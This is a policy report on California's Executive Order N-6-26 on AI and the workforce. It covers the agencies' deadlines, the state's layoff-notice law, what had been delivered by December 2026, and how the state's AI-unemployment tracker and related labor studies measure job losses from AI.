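# The agency recommendations due under California's AI workforce order N-6-26

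## What the order asked of state agencies, and by when

*Executive Order N-6-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on May 21, 2026, contains fourteen numbered items on artificial intelligence (AI) and work. Two of them, on the state's layoff-notice law and the help available to people who lose their jobs, called for recommendations to the governor by November 17, 2026, on how California should respond to job losses from AI. As of early December, the recommendations do not appear to be public. The other items cover research, a data dashboard, union contracts, job training, employee ownership and ways of steering AI toward public purposes.

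The state released a different report on November 18, one day after the deadline. It deals with dangerous AI models rather than jobs, and appears to answer a separate September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor's office announced proposals for independent testing of powerful models, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

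### The week of the signing

Newsom signed the order on a Thursday, a day after Meta, the owner of Facebook, told about 8,000 employees, roughly 10% of its staff, that they were losing their jobs. Another 7,000 were moving to AI projects, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*. CalMatters (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited AI in a memo after the cuts, and that Cisco and Block had recently cited it after laying off thousands. A company that cites AI may mean that software is taking over people's tasks, or that it is cutting jobs to help pay for AI. Meta had forecast capital spending almost double the previous year's, and press reports in March had described its planned layoffs partly as a way to pay for AI infrastructure.

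Unions were also pressing Newsom. In February, Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, joined California labor leaders and others in pledging not to support a Newsom presidential campaign in 2028 unless he acted to protect workers from AI. CalMatters reported that one of their grievances was his veto of a bill limiting the use of automated systems to fire people. The state Senate passed a new version of the bill two days before he signed the order.

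The same day, May 19, Newsom told an audience in Washington that "the whole system has to be reimagined" and spoke of wage replacement and universal basic capital, the idea of giving everyone a stake in income-producing assets. The order is much more modest than the speech. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state would explore, but the order never uses the phrase. Its closest provisions are a review of stock as compensation for displaced workers (item 3a) and support for employee-owned companies (item 10).

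Newsom had presented his final budget plan a week before issuing the order, StateScoop noted, and his term ends in January 2027. The law firm Reed Smith thought the order could be his "gubernatorial swan song" and a talking point for a presidential run.

### Legal force

An executive order in California is an instruction from the governor to the executive branch. The Legislature makes law, and a governor can change private parties' obligations to one another only where the Constitution or a statute already authorizes it.

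The clearest example involves the same layoff-notice law that the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA) had to review for November. In March 2020 Newsom used his emergency powers to suspend the law's 60-day notice period for some pandemic layoffs. Employers instead had to give notice "as soon as practicable" and include a statement about unemployment benefits, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022). The suspension lasted until July 1, 2021, according to *FAQs WARN*, from the state's Employment Development Department (EDD). The 2020 order changed private employers' obligations immediately, but it relied on the California Emergency Services Act.

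Even with that statute behind him, Newsom had to defend his pandemic orders in court. A Superior Court judge suspended his order on the November 2020 election as "an impermissible use of legislative powers," but the ruling was later stayed (*National Law Review*, *What Authority Exactly Does The Governor Have Under The Emergency Services Act?*). In May 2021 an appeals court found no unconstitutional delegation of legislative power (Cal Cities, *California Appellate Court upholds the validity of Governor’s executive orders*, 2021).

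A governor has less authority outside an emergency. In December 2008 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered two unpaid days off a month for most executive-branch workers. The order needed the Legislature's consent even though the state was the workers' employer. The California Supreme Court upheld it because the Legislature had ratified it, as a later court recounted in *Brown v. Chiang*.

N-6-26 directs state bodies and does not invoke emergency powers. It only makes a request of universities and colleges (item 12), and it places no duty on private employers. Reed Smith's summary lists "biannual employer reporting" among the order's directives, which could wrongly suggest that employers must report. Under item 6, EDD reports by summarizing feedback from businesses, and the order does not compel any business to supply that feedback.

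The order ends with a disclaimer that it gives nobody a right or benefit enforceable in court against the state, its agencies or its employees, so a union or a laid-off worker could not rely on it to sue an agency that missed a deadline. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* that the order "does not have the force of law". That is fair for employers, but departments that answer to the governor would normally treat "shall" as an instruction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded in its analysis *SB 951* (2026) that the order commissions several studies but does not empower workers to deal with AI in their workplaces.

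### The agencies

LWDA has most of the work with deadlines. One of its departments, EDD, collects payroll taxes, publishes job-market data, receives layoff notices and runs the state's unemployment insurance, which pays eligible people who lose a job weekly benefits based on their past wages. A related program, Work Sharing, pays partial benefits when an employer cuts hours instead of jobs.

The Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz) handles employee ownership and help for small businesses that want to use AI. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) had to recommend ways to encourage AI that serves the public good. GovOps also prepared the November 18 safety report, which adds to the confusion between the two. The Department of Finance and the Jobs First Council, which works on regional economic development, have supporting roles.

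### The calendar

Newsom set some deadlines as calendar dates and others as a number of days from "the issuance of this Order". Counting May 22 as day one, the 90th day is August 19 and the 180th is November 17. Dechert's *Governor Newsom’s AI Executive Order* (2026) also gives August 19 for the first group, and Duane Morris also gives November 17 for the last. Dechert's note mistakenly gives October 15 for the review of the layoff-notice law, for which item 2 sets a 180-day limit.

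| Due | Item | Responsible | Assignment | Recipient or outlet in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 19, 2026 (90 days) | 1 | LWDA, GO-Biz, Department of Finance | Review of research on AI's effects on the workforce, including early warning signals | The Governor |
| August 19, 2026 (90 days) | 7 | EDD | Dashboard of AI's effects on employment, using unemployment insurance data | None named; EDD must "launch" it |
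| October 15, 2026 | 4 | LWDA | Review of how collective bargaining deals with new technology | None named |
| October 15, 2026 | 5 | LWDA; EDD for the playbook | Review of training programs; an AI "playbook" for helping displaced workers | None named |
| October 15, 2026 | 9 | GovOps | Options for encouraging AI that serves the public good | The Governor |
| November 17, 2026 (180 days) | 2 | LWDA | Recommendations on revising the layoff-notice law | The Governor |
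| November 17, 2026 (180 days) | 3a | LWDA | Review of the safety net, including severance, stock and subsidized jobs | The Governor |
| November 17, 2026 (180 days) | 3b | LWDA | Workplan to raise awareness of and enrollment in programs such as Work Sharing | The Governor |
| November 17, 2026 (180 days) | 3c | LWDA | Promotion of volunteer and service openings for the long-term unemployed | None named |
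| November 17, 2026 (180 days) | 3d | LWDA | Recommendations on connecting unemployed people with training | The Governor |
| Twice a year through 2027 | 6 | EDD | Summary of what businesses report about technology and hiring | The California Labor Market Review |

The October 15 deadline in item 5 of the table is open to interpretation. It appears in the sentence about LWDA's review of training, but the sentence about EDD's playbook gives no date. The Assembly committee read the deadline as covering both, which is the natural reading.

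The remaining items have no deadline. They include support for regions with high unemployment (item 8), the two GO-Biz assignments (items 10 and 11) and a single online platform where residents can find the social services they may qualify for (item 13). Under item 14, agencies must incorporate residents' input from Engaged California into all of this work as far as practicable. Engaged California is an online forum for public deliberation that opened a round on AI and jobs in May.

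The 180-day deadline falls in November, after Election Day, as Fisher Phillips pointed out in *California Governor Aims to Soften AI’s Impact on Workers*. It also falls after September 30, the last day for Newsom to act on bills from his final scheduled legislative session, as CalMatters noted in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). Unless there is a special session, any bill that grows out of the recommendations will go to his successor.

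### Delivery without publication

Items 2 and 3 require LWDA to deliver documents "to the Governor", except for 3c, which requires action but no document. Nothing in the order requires LWDA or the Governor to publish what LWDA delivers. The only clause on publicity calls for "widespread publicity and notice" of the order itself. Dechert told employers that reports were due "to be published" by August 19, but the order uses the verb "provide" for the research review in item 1, which also goes to the Governor.

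LWDA could have given the Governor every document on time, and the Governor could be holding them, without either breaching the order. The absence of a public copy since November 17 is therefore weak evidence that LWDA missed its deadline, but it also gives no reason to assume that LWDA met it.

### The layoff-notice law before the 2026 amendment

Item 2 concerns the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or Cal-WARN, the state's counterpart to the federal WARN Act. Newsom wanted revisions that would let it provide "early warning data" on industry trends. The rules described below are those in force when he signed the order. SB 951, which he approved on September 30, 2026, adds a disclosure for layoffs caused by AI but does not change the coverage thresholds, notice period or penalties, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

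Cal-WARN applies to a "covered establishment", an industrial or commercial facility that has employed 75 or more people at some point in the past 12 months. Part-time staff count, but everyone counted must have worked for the employer for at least 6 of the previous 12 months. Three events require notice under the statutory definitions, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces. A mass layoff is the loss of 50 or more employees at the establishment within any 30-day period. A relocation moves all or nearly all of its operations 100 miles or more away. A termination is the end of all or nearly all operations there, regardless of how many employees lose their jobs. Moving a call center abroad also requires notice, according to EDD's guidance, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*.

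The employer must give 60 days' written notice to the affected employees, EDD, the local workforce development board (which organizes job-search help and training) and the chief elected official of each affected city and county. The notice lists the job titles, the number of people in each and their departure dates. Since the start of 2026, it must also state whether the employer will arrange help for these employees through the local board or someone else. Before SB 951, Cal-WARN did not specifically require employers to disclose that AI or automation was behind the cuts. EDD publishes a report on the notices every Tuesday and Thursday, so the state already had a frequently updated record of large layoffs, but it included little about their causes.

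California's rules apply more broadly than the federal ones. Federal law covers employers with 100 or more full-time workers, and a layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if it affects at least a third of the full-time workforce at the site. If an office of 400 full-time staff stays open but lays off 60 of them in one month, Cal-WARN applies. The federal layoff rule does not, because 60 people are only 15% of the workforce.

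An employer that fails to notify its workers of a layoff owes each of them back pay and the value of lost benefits, including medical costs their plan would have covered, for up to 60 days or half the number of days they had worked there, whichever is shorter. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1402* sets the pay rate at the worker's final rate or three-year average, whichever is higher. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1403* sets a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or $30,000 for a full 60 days, for failing to notify EDD and the local officials. The employer avoids that penalty if it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. Workers can sue, and the Labor Commissioner can investigate.

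Exemptions cover seasonal jobs, some project work in film, construction and similar industries, and layoffs made necessary by a physical calamity or act of war. An employer that was seeking new capital or business can sometimes avoid giving notice of a closure or relocation, but not of a mass layoff.

Job losses that never take the form of a large layoff are the harder problem for Newsom's purpose. Companies may shift work to AI by restructuring gradually or not replacing people who quit, and Reuters (2026) noted that such changes may not trigger Cal-WARN even when they add up to many jobs. Two rounds of 40 layoffs six weeks apart stay under the 50-person threshold, and a hiring freeze does not trigger the law. When a notice is due, EDD receives it only after the employer has decided on the cuts.

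## What agencies had delivered by early December 2026

By early December 2026, the dashboard on AI and unemployment required by item 7 was the only product of the order that was clearly public. The state had also published the findings of Engaged California, the consultation that agencies were directed to use under item 14. There was no public sign of the research review due in August or of LWDA's work due in October and November. No item is classed as "reported as delivered but not public", because no statement was found from an agency or the Governor acknowledging an unpublished document.

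| Item | Assignment | Due | Status | Product, or basis for the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review of research on AI and work | August 19 | No public trace found | One web search, which returned previews only |
| 2 | Recommendations on the layoff-notice law | November 17 | No public trace found | One web search for items 2 and 3, previews only |
| 3a–3d | Safety-net review, Work Sharing workplan, service openings, links to training | November 17 | No public trace found | Same search as item 2 |
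| 4 | Review of collective bargaining | October 15 | No public trace found | One web search for LWDA's October reviews, previews only |
| 5 | Review of training programs | October 15 | No public trace found | Same search as item 4 |
| 5 | EDD's AI playbook | October 15, on the natural reading | Not searched for | None |
| 6 | Summary of feedback from businesses | Twice a year through 2027 | Not searched for | Belongs in EDD's California Labor Market Review |
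| 7 | Dashboard | August 19 | Published June 25 | EDD's website |
| 8 | Support for regions with high unemployment | None | Not searched for | The order names no document |
| 9 | Options for AI that serves the public good | October 15 | Not searched for | None |
| 10 | Employee ownership | None | Not searched for | The order names no document |
| 11 | Small-business AI adoption | None | Not searched for | The order asks for education and outreach |
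| 12 | Higher education | None | Not searched for | A request, which colleges may decline |
| 13 | Single benefits platform | None | No public trace found | A related prototype, AskCA, which the Governor credits to another order |
| 14 | Use of Engaged California's findings | None | Findings published October 13 | Engaged California's website |

Where this report says "no public trace found," the searches mostly returned articles written before the deadlines. In May, for example, Duane Morris told employers what LWDA would be reviewing. Virginia Young of the California Employers Association, writing in July, expected the layoff-notice review "in late November" (*Will California's WARN Act Catch Up With AI?*, 2026).

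These were general web searches using an index that runs months late, so they could easily have missed a document posted in October or November. They did not include a page-by-page check of the agencies' websites or a search of news coverage for the 180-day recommendations. The result is slightly stronger evidence about the research review, which was due in August, but even there it does not establish that the agencies were late.

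### The dashboard

EDD delivered the California AI-Unemployment Tracker 55 days before its deadline. The Governor's office announced the tracker on June 25 in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (2026) and described it as part of the workforce order. Anyone can view the tracker and download its data from EDD's page *AI and the Labor Market*. EDD planned monthly updates, with October's figures scheduled for November 12 and November's for December 17.

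An accompanying report, *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, found no statewide surge in layoffs among workers in highly AI-exposed occupations as of May. The report is by researchers at the UCLA site of the California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research center at the University of California.

That report analyzes the state's own unemployment claims, so it should not be counted as the review of the academic literature called for in item 1.

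### The AI safety report and Executive Order N-9-26

The November 18 safety report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, was due on almost the same day as LWDA's recommendations. Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on September 18, required GovOps to submit it by November 16. The order's preamble repeats a passage from N-6-26 about "more broadly sharing the economic benefits with workers" in industries affected by AI.

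None of N-9-26's three instructions is about jobs, however. The first two set 2027 deadlines for carrying out new laws on independent AI verification organizations and AI auditors. The third asks GovOps whether changes to the state's AI safety laws would be technically feasible and effective. It lists four possible changes:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large AI developers
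- having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models
- making developers report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model

The Governor's office did not give the order's number in the main text of its November 18 announcement. It described an order that convened experts on AI safety law and told agencies to speed up work on the same two new laws, and only N-9-26 fits that description. The announcement does not credit LWDA. GovOps consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

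Like N-6-26, N-9-26 did not require publication, but Newsom published the GovOps recommendations two days after the deadline. He largely decides how quickly documents like these come out.

### Other projects that resemble the assignments

The state's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) runs the single online platform mentioned in item 13. On September 9, Newsom introduced ODI's AskCA, an AI assistant that is supposed to become a single entry point to state and local services. AskCA may well be the platform item 13 refers to, but the Governor's office, in *Government, made easier* (2026), presented it as the result of N-5-26, his March order on the state's own use of AI.

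AskCA was also still a prototype, and ODI was looking for adult volunteers to test it. Early testers included more than 140 fire recovery leaders and wildfire survivors but only a dozen job seekers, according to *Newsom Unveils AskCA, AI Assistant to Help Californians Navigate State Services* (2026).

For item 9, GovOps could recommend reserving computing power for AI research that benefits the public. On December 1, the CalComputer Consortium was still preparing a related statewide assessment of AI computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). Nothing found so far connects the assessment to the order.

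EDD's AI playbook may also be related to an AI workforce strategy that the California Workforce Association is developing for local workforce boards. The Governor's office said in June that the state had put nearly $750,000 into the strategy. The playbook is supposed to involve local boards too, but EDD is responsible for it, and the announcement listed the strategy among the state's other training investments.

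### What Engaged California heard

ODI had piloted Engaged California after the January 2025 Los Angeles fires, when residents' comments led to 19 recommendations for the recovery. The round on AI was the first open to the whole state. From May 7 to July 2, 2026, Californians could fill in a questionnaire called *Impact of AI on work* (2026). It asked about their experience of AI at work and how they expected AI to affect the economy, and it let them suggest government actions, according to the Governor's office in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026).

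The second phase consisted of small online discussions with a facilitator. ODI planned to choose members by lottery from questionnaire respondents who had said they were interested, and to base the topics on the questionnaire responses, according to its article *California wants to hear from you on AI*. The Governor's office had promised groups "reflective of the California workforce". A lottery among volunteers would not produce such groups by itself, so the organizers would have to correct for differences between the volunteers and the workforce.

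More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. That is enough to bring out a wide range of concerns and ideas, but because the participants volunteered, their responses are a weak basis for estimating how common any view is in a state of about 39 million.

Newsom announced the findings on October 13. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely. One participant asked for transparency around data centers, and another asked for bias tests before companies release their models.

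None of those three themes is specifically about losing a job, which is odd for a consultation on AI and work. They would be more useful to someone drafting AI safety rules than to LWDA, which had to decide what to recommend on layoff notices, severance and retraining. The individual comments may be more helpful. GovTech, a news outlet that covers government technology, reports that ODI has released the raw data for independent analysis, so a union or an employer group could search it for what participants said about layoffs.

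The findings also came late for some of the agencies. By October 13, the research review was almost eight weeks overdue. That left two days before the October 15 assignments were due and five weeks for LWDA to use the findings in its November recommendations. Agencies could have used the July questionnaire responses if ODI shared them, but there is no way to tell how much they did without the finished documents.

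### Asking for the documents

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request a state agency's records without giving a reason. The agency must disclose the records unless an exemption applies. A request could establish whether LWDA delivered its recommendations even if LWDA refuses to release them.

LWDA is a better place to request the documents than the Governor's office, because it was responsible for them and should have kept copies, and because the Act gives special protection to the Governor's correspondence. For the research review in item 1, a requester could also ask GO-Biz and the Department of Finance, which shared the assignment.

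The request should describe the records specifically enough for staff to find them. It could cover the final version of each document that LWDA submitted to the Governor under items 2, 3a, 3b and 3d of Executive Order N-6-26. It should separately list the cover letter, email or other record that shows when LWDA sent each one. A request for everything LWDA has on AI and jobs would take far longer to answer. A written request is best because it establishes the date of the request and requires the agency to put any refusal in writing.

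The agency then has 10 calendar days to decide whether it has records it must disclose and to tell the requester. It can take up to 14 more days in unusual circumstances, such as when it needs to consult another agency with a substantial interest in the request. LWDA might well want to consult the Governor's office. If LWDA received a request on December 7, its decision would be due by December 17, or by December 31 with the full extension.

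Those deadlines apply only to the decision. If LWDA agrees to release the records, it has to estimate when they will be available, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for providing them. Looking at records is free, and the agency can normally charge only the direct cost of making copies.

If LWDA answers that it has no such records, it probably had not submitted the documents, although it may have filed them under a different description. If it withholds records under an exemption, the records exist but could be drafts. Requesting the cover letter separately helps because a dated letter would prove delivery even if LWDA withheld the report.

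LWDA or the Governor's office could try several exemptions:

- **Drafts.** The Act protects preliminary drafts, notes and internal memos that an agency does not normally keep, if the public interest in withholding them clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. This fits working versions much better than a final report that LWDA has submitted.
- **The Governor's correspondence.** Agencies do not have to disclose correspondence to or from the Governor and his staff. The cover letter is the most vulnerable here. LWDA might argue that the attached report is correspondence as well, but the California Supreme Court has read the word fairly narrowly. In *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991) it held that the Governor's appointment calendars were not correspondence.
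- **The public interest.** An agency can withhold any record if it shows that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. The Governor won *Times Mirror* on this ground, because the court thought that releasing his calendars would expose how he made decisions. His office could say the same about recommendations that he is still considering.

The last argument is weaker for factual material. Under item 3a, for example, LWDA is to compare how other countries support displaced workers, and a description of foreign severance rules reveals little about the Governor's thinking. When only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

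The Act provides no administrative appeal. A requester who thinks LWDA is wrong can ask it to reconsider or go to superior court, where a judge can inspect the documents in private. If the requester wins, the agency pays the requester's court costs and reasonable attorney fees.

A lawsuit would almost certainly outlast Newsom's term. When he leaves, his office's records go to the State Archives and he can restrict public access to them for decades, but LWDA keeps its own copies.

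## Measuring AI's effect on jobs

Besides policy proposals, Newsom asked for evidence, which is to come from the dashboard (item 7), the research review (item 1) and the summaries of business feedback (item 6). The dashboard shows no statewide surge in unemployment claims from the occupations most exposed to AI, but claims from exposed workers have risen in the Bay Area and among college graduates. AI may not be the reason for these increases. The dashboard does not show when companies stop hiring, which may be the main way AI has affected young workers so far.

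### How the dashboard works

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker, which EDD built with the California Policy Lab, matches each unemployment claim with an estimate of the claimant's AI exposure, or how much of their former job AI could do or assist with.

According to EDD, the tracker counts initial claims, which include new applications for benefits and claims that people reopen after a period of work, so the same person can appear more than once in a year. Applicants pick their last occupation from a standard list, and EDD does not verify the choice. The data go back to January 2017, but the charts leave out March 2020 through January 2022 because pandemic claims would have dwarfed those from other months.

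The tracker then scores occupations in two ways. One, called "potential," comes from a 2024 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it could not. The occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. If a casino cashier had three equally important tasks that scored 1, 0.5 and 0, the job would score 0.5.

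The "observed" measure uses Anthropic's data on which tasks people brought to Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. It shows how Claude use was divided among occupations, so a low score can simply mean that people in that line of work prefer another AI tool. The two measures often disagree, as these figures from Hyman and colleagues' technical appendix show:

| Occupation | Potential exposure | Share of Claude use |
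|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 100% | 0.36% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 97.5% | 0.04% |
| Computer programmers | 95.0% | 6.16% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |
| Statistical assistants | 89.1% | 3.35% |

Matching these scores to claims introduces some error. EDD's claims use broad codes from an older federal list of job titles, and a single code can cover more than a dozen modern occupations. The tracker gives everyone under a code the same score, an average weighted by how many Californians worked in each occupation in 2021. One code combines bookkeepers, who score 0.80 on the potential measure, with stock clerks, who score 0.18. The combined score is 0.53, which puts both in the most exposed group.

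Claims fall into three groups by exposure. On the potential measure, scores of 0.49 or more, which were roughly the top quarter, count as high exposure, and those below 0.12 count as low. Customer service representatives and software developers are in the high group, and truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low one. Users can follow each group over time and break it down by age, education, gender, race and ethnicity, industry and region.

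The lab updates the tracker monthly, usually about two weeks after the month ends. Most published trends are three-month averages, which smooth out noise but are slow to show real changes. If monthly claims from one group jumped by 3,000 and stayed at that level, the average would rise by only 1,000 in the first month and take three months to show the full increase.

### What it has found

The first results came out with the tracker in June. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) compares claims through May 2026 with claims before the pandemic and before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Statewide, claims from occupations with high, moderate and low exposure to AI moved roughly in parallel. Highly exposed occupations produced 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the researchers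 did not find a statistically significant increase.

Claims did rise among highly exposed workers with a bachelor's degree, from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, reversing about two-thirds of the increase.

In the Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed elevated compared with the rest of the state. The tracker uses a narrower definition of the Bay Area than usual, covering San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties. It also assigns claims by where people live, so an engineer who lives in Oakland and loses a job in San Francisco counts toward the East Bay.

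Claims from exposed workers also rose in information and professional services, two industry groups that include much of the technology sector. The researchers found no large differences by race, ethnicity, gender or age.

The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) describes every monthly change in claims from July to October as within the range of recent fluctuations. In the three months to October, workers in highly exposed occupations filed a seasonally adjusted average of about 49,800 claims a month on the potential measure, down 1.3% from the previous reading, and about 64,500 on the observed measure, down 2.0%.

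September's unadjusted averages are easy to misread. They fell by 4.4% on the potential measure and 9.1% on the observed one, but the lab reported a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims, probably because claims usually fall at that time of year and fell less than usual this year. The adjusted figures are better for spotting a warning, and September's unadjusted averages can't be compared directly with October's adjusted ones.

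### Did AI cause the increases?

Item 7 directed EDD to use unemployment insurance data for a dashboard showing "AI's impacts on employment", but those data cannot isolate AI's impacts. The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) states that the tracker cannot determine whether AI caused a particular layoff, and that no existing dataset can do so definitively.

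The biggest complication is that the occupations most exposed to AI include many technology jobs, and technology companies had other reasons to cut staff. They hired heavily during the pandemic, and many shrank after interest rates rose. Claims from college graduates in exposed occupations peaked in July 2023, only eight months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have replaced many people with it. Hyman and colleagues think the 2023 increase probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic. They find it harder to explain why claims were still elevated in 2025 and 2026.

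The researchers' best evidence comes from comparing highly exposed workers in the Bay Area with highly exposed workers elsewhere in California. Claims from the two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT, but the Bay Area's claims were persistently higher afterward. This makes it less likely that the difference reflects an older trend. But the Bay Area also has far more technology companies than the rest of the state, so a technology slump would produce the same pattern.

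The comparison of exposed and less exposed college graduates is weaker, because the two groups were already following different trends before ChatGPT. All of these comparisons also use only one number per group per month, so the researchers could not calculate standard errors, the usual measure of how much of a difference might be due to chance.

The tracker counts claims rather than claims per worker. If California had 20% more software developers than in 2019 and the same proportion lost their jobs, claims from developers would rise by 20%. Employment figures for each occupation would help readers tell whether claims rose because the workforce grew or because workers became more likely to be laid off.

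AI could also cause job losses outside the tracker's high-exposure group. For example, a company might lay off warehouse staff to pay for data centers. Their claims would count as low exposure even though AI spending led to the layoffs.

The researchers tested whether the tracker could detect known cases. They chose six large employers whose mass layoffs in 2024 and 2025 were plausibly linked to AI, according to company statements and news coverage, and took the dates from their layoff notices. Employees of the six had been filing about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among highly exposed workers, and about 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The test shows that claims respond quickly to a large layoff, but not that AI caused the layoffs. The researchers also knew which employers to look at, and someone reading the statewide chart would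 not.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Suppose an accounting firm in Los Angeles normally hires 100 graduates a year. In 2026 it gives its existing staff AI tools and hires no graduates. It lays nobody off, so nobody files a claim, the tracker does not change, and the firm does not have to give a layoff notice.

There are still 100 fewer jobs for new accountants that year. Some of the graduates who would have filled them may be unemployed, but most probably have not earned enough to qualify for benefits. If one of them works in a restaurant for a year, loses that job and files a claim, it will appear under restaurant work, which has low AI exposure. The tracker would have failed to record AI's effect on her career and then counted her in the wrong group.

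Claims data also leave out the self-employed, people whose immigration status makes them ineligible, and many who find another job quickly. Well-paid workers may not bother to apply, since benefits are capped at $450 a week. Exposed workers still make up 30% of claims, but these gaps mean the tracker undercounts layoffs by an unknown amount.

The gap is worst for young people. The tracker's charts omit claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are small and noisy, although the downloadable file includes them. Researchers have found the clearest signs of an effect among these workers.

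EDD may be able to fill part of the gap. After the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics released groupings of occupations by AI exposure, EDD's director, Nancy Farias, wrote that the department was working to combine measures like these with California's employment data (*EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*). If the results include the number of workers in each occupation by age, they could reveal a hiring freeze, which unemployment claims don't show.

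### What employers say

Another way to find out whether AI is behind job losses is to ask employers. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers and the reasons they give. From January through November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, compared with about 55,000 in all of 2025.

That is a big increase, but the count depends on what companies choose to say. Citing AI can make a layoff look like a sign of progress instead of weak sales, while a company worried about its reputation might avoid mentioning AI. A company that cites AI may also mean that it is cutting staff to help pay for the technology, as Meta did in May. The figures cover announced cuts, which companies can change or spread over several years, and leave out cuts that employers don't announce.

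The Challenger count is consistent with the tracker. It works out to roughly 13,000 cuts a month nationwide. Even if a third were in California, that would be about 4,300 a month. If 58% of those workers filed claims, as in the researchers' test, they would add about 2,500 claims a month, or 5% of the current total from highly exposed occupations. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in the statewide figures, especially if it built up gradually. The tracker is good evidence against a very large number of AI layoffs, but not against a moderate number.

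The Challenger count is most useful to policymakers as an early way to find companies to contact, because an announcement names the company and can come before the layoffs. Layoff notices may become a better source once SB 951's AI disclosure and EDD's related reporting duties take effect. New York already asks employers about AI and automation on its layoff-notice form.

EDD's summaries of business feedback under item 6 could help with the hiring problem. The accounting firm in the example could report that it had stopped recruiting graduates, which neither the tracker nor the Challenger count would show. It is unclear whether EDD has published a summary yet.

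The usefulness of the summaries will depend on how EDD collects the feedback. The order does not specify how many businesses EDD should hear from or how it should choose them. Comments from whoever responds would provide useful examples but would not be a good way to measure a trend. EDD would learn more by asking the same representative group of employers every six months how many entry-level workers they hired, how many they had planned to hire, and whether AI affected their hiring.

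### Payroll studies of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. It uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. In the August 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

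Part of the 13% relative decline can come from growth in other occupations, and employers can shrink a young workforce by not replacing people who leave or turn 26, so the figure does not mean that 13% of these young people lost their jobs.

The researchers tried to rule out other causes by comparing workers within the same company. This should remove the effect of a company-wide cutback, such as a retailer's after a bad year. It cannot remove the effect of a slump that hits one occupation at many companies, such as software development after interest rates rose. The result held when they excluded technology firms, which makes the technology slump a less convincing explanation, though companies in other industries also employ software developers.

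Another reason for caution is that ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers. Hyman and colleagues also point out that changes in headcount combine layoffs, departures and slower hiring, and that earlier studies lacked direct information on workers' education. The Stanford study's main sample includes only companies that stayed in ADP's records throughout the period. This keeps changes in ADP's customer list from distorting the trend, but it leaves out new companies, which may be hiring some of the young people that older companies are not hiring.

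Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger reached a similar conclusion in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job postings instead of payroll data. Their data covered about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The decline came mainly from slower hiring, as at the accounting firm in the example, rather than from more departures.

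Their weak point is the definition of an adopter. Most companies that use AI never advertise for an AI integrator, and those that do may be unusual in ways that affect junior hiring, such as having hired too many juniors in 2021.

Other research has found little effect. The Yale Budget Lab found no significant trend in the AI exposure of unemployed people in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that employers that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment patterns. These results are compatible with the Stanford ones, because young workers in highly exposed jobs are a small enough part of the workforce that a decline in their employment might not show up in a national average. The Danish study is a stronger challenge because it looked directly at adoption by employers, but Danish companies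 may respond differently from American ones.

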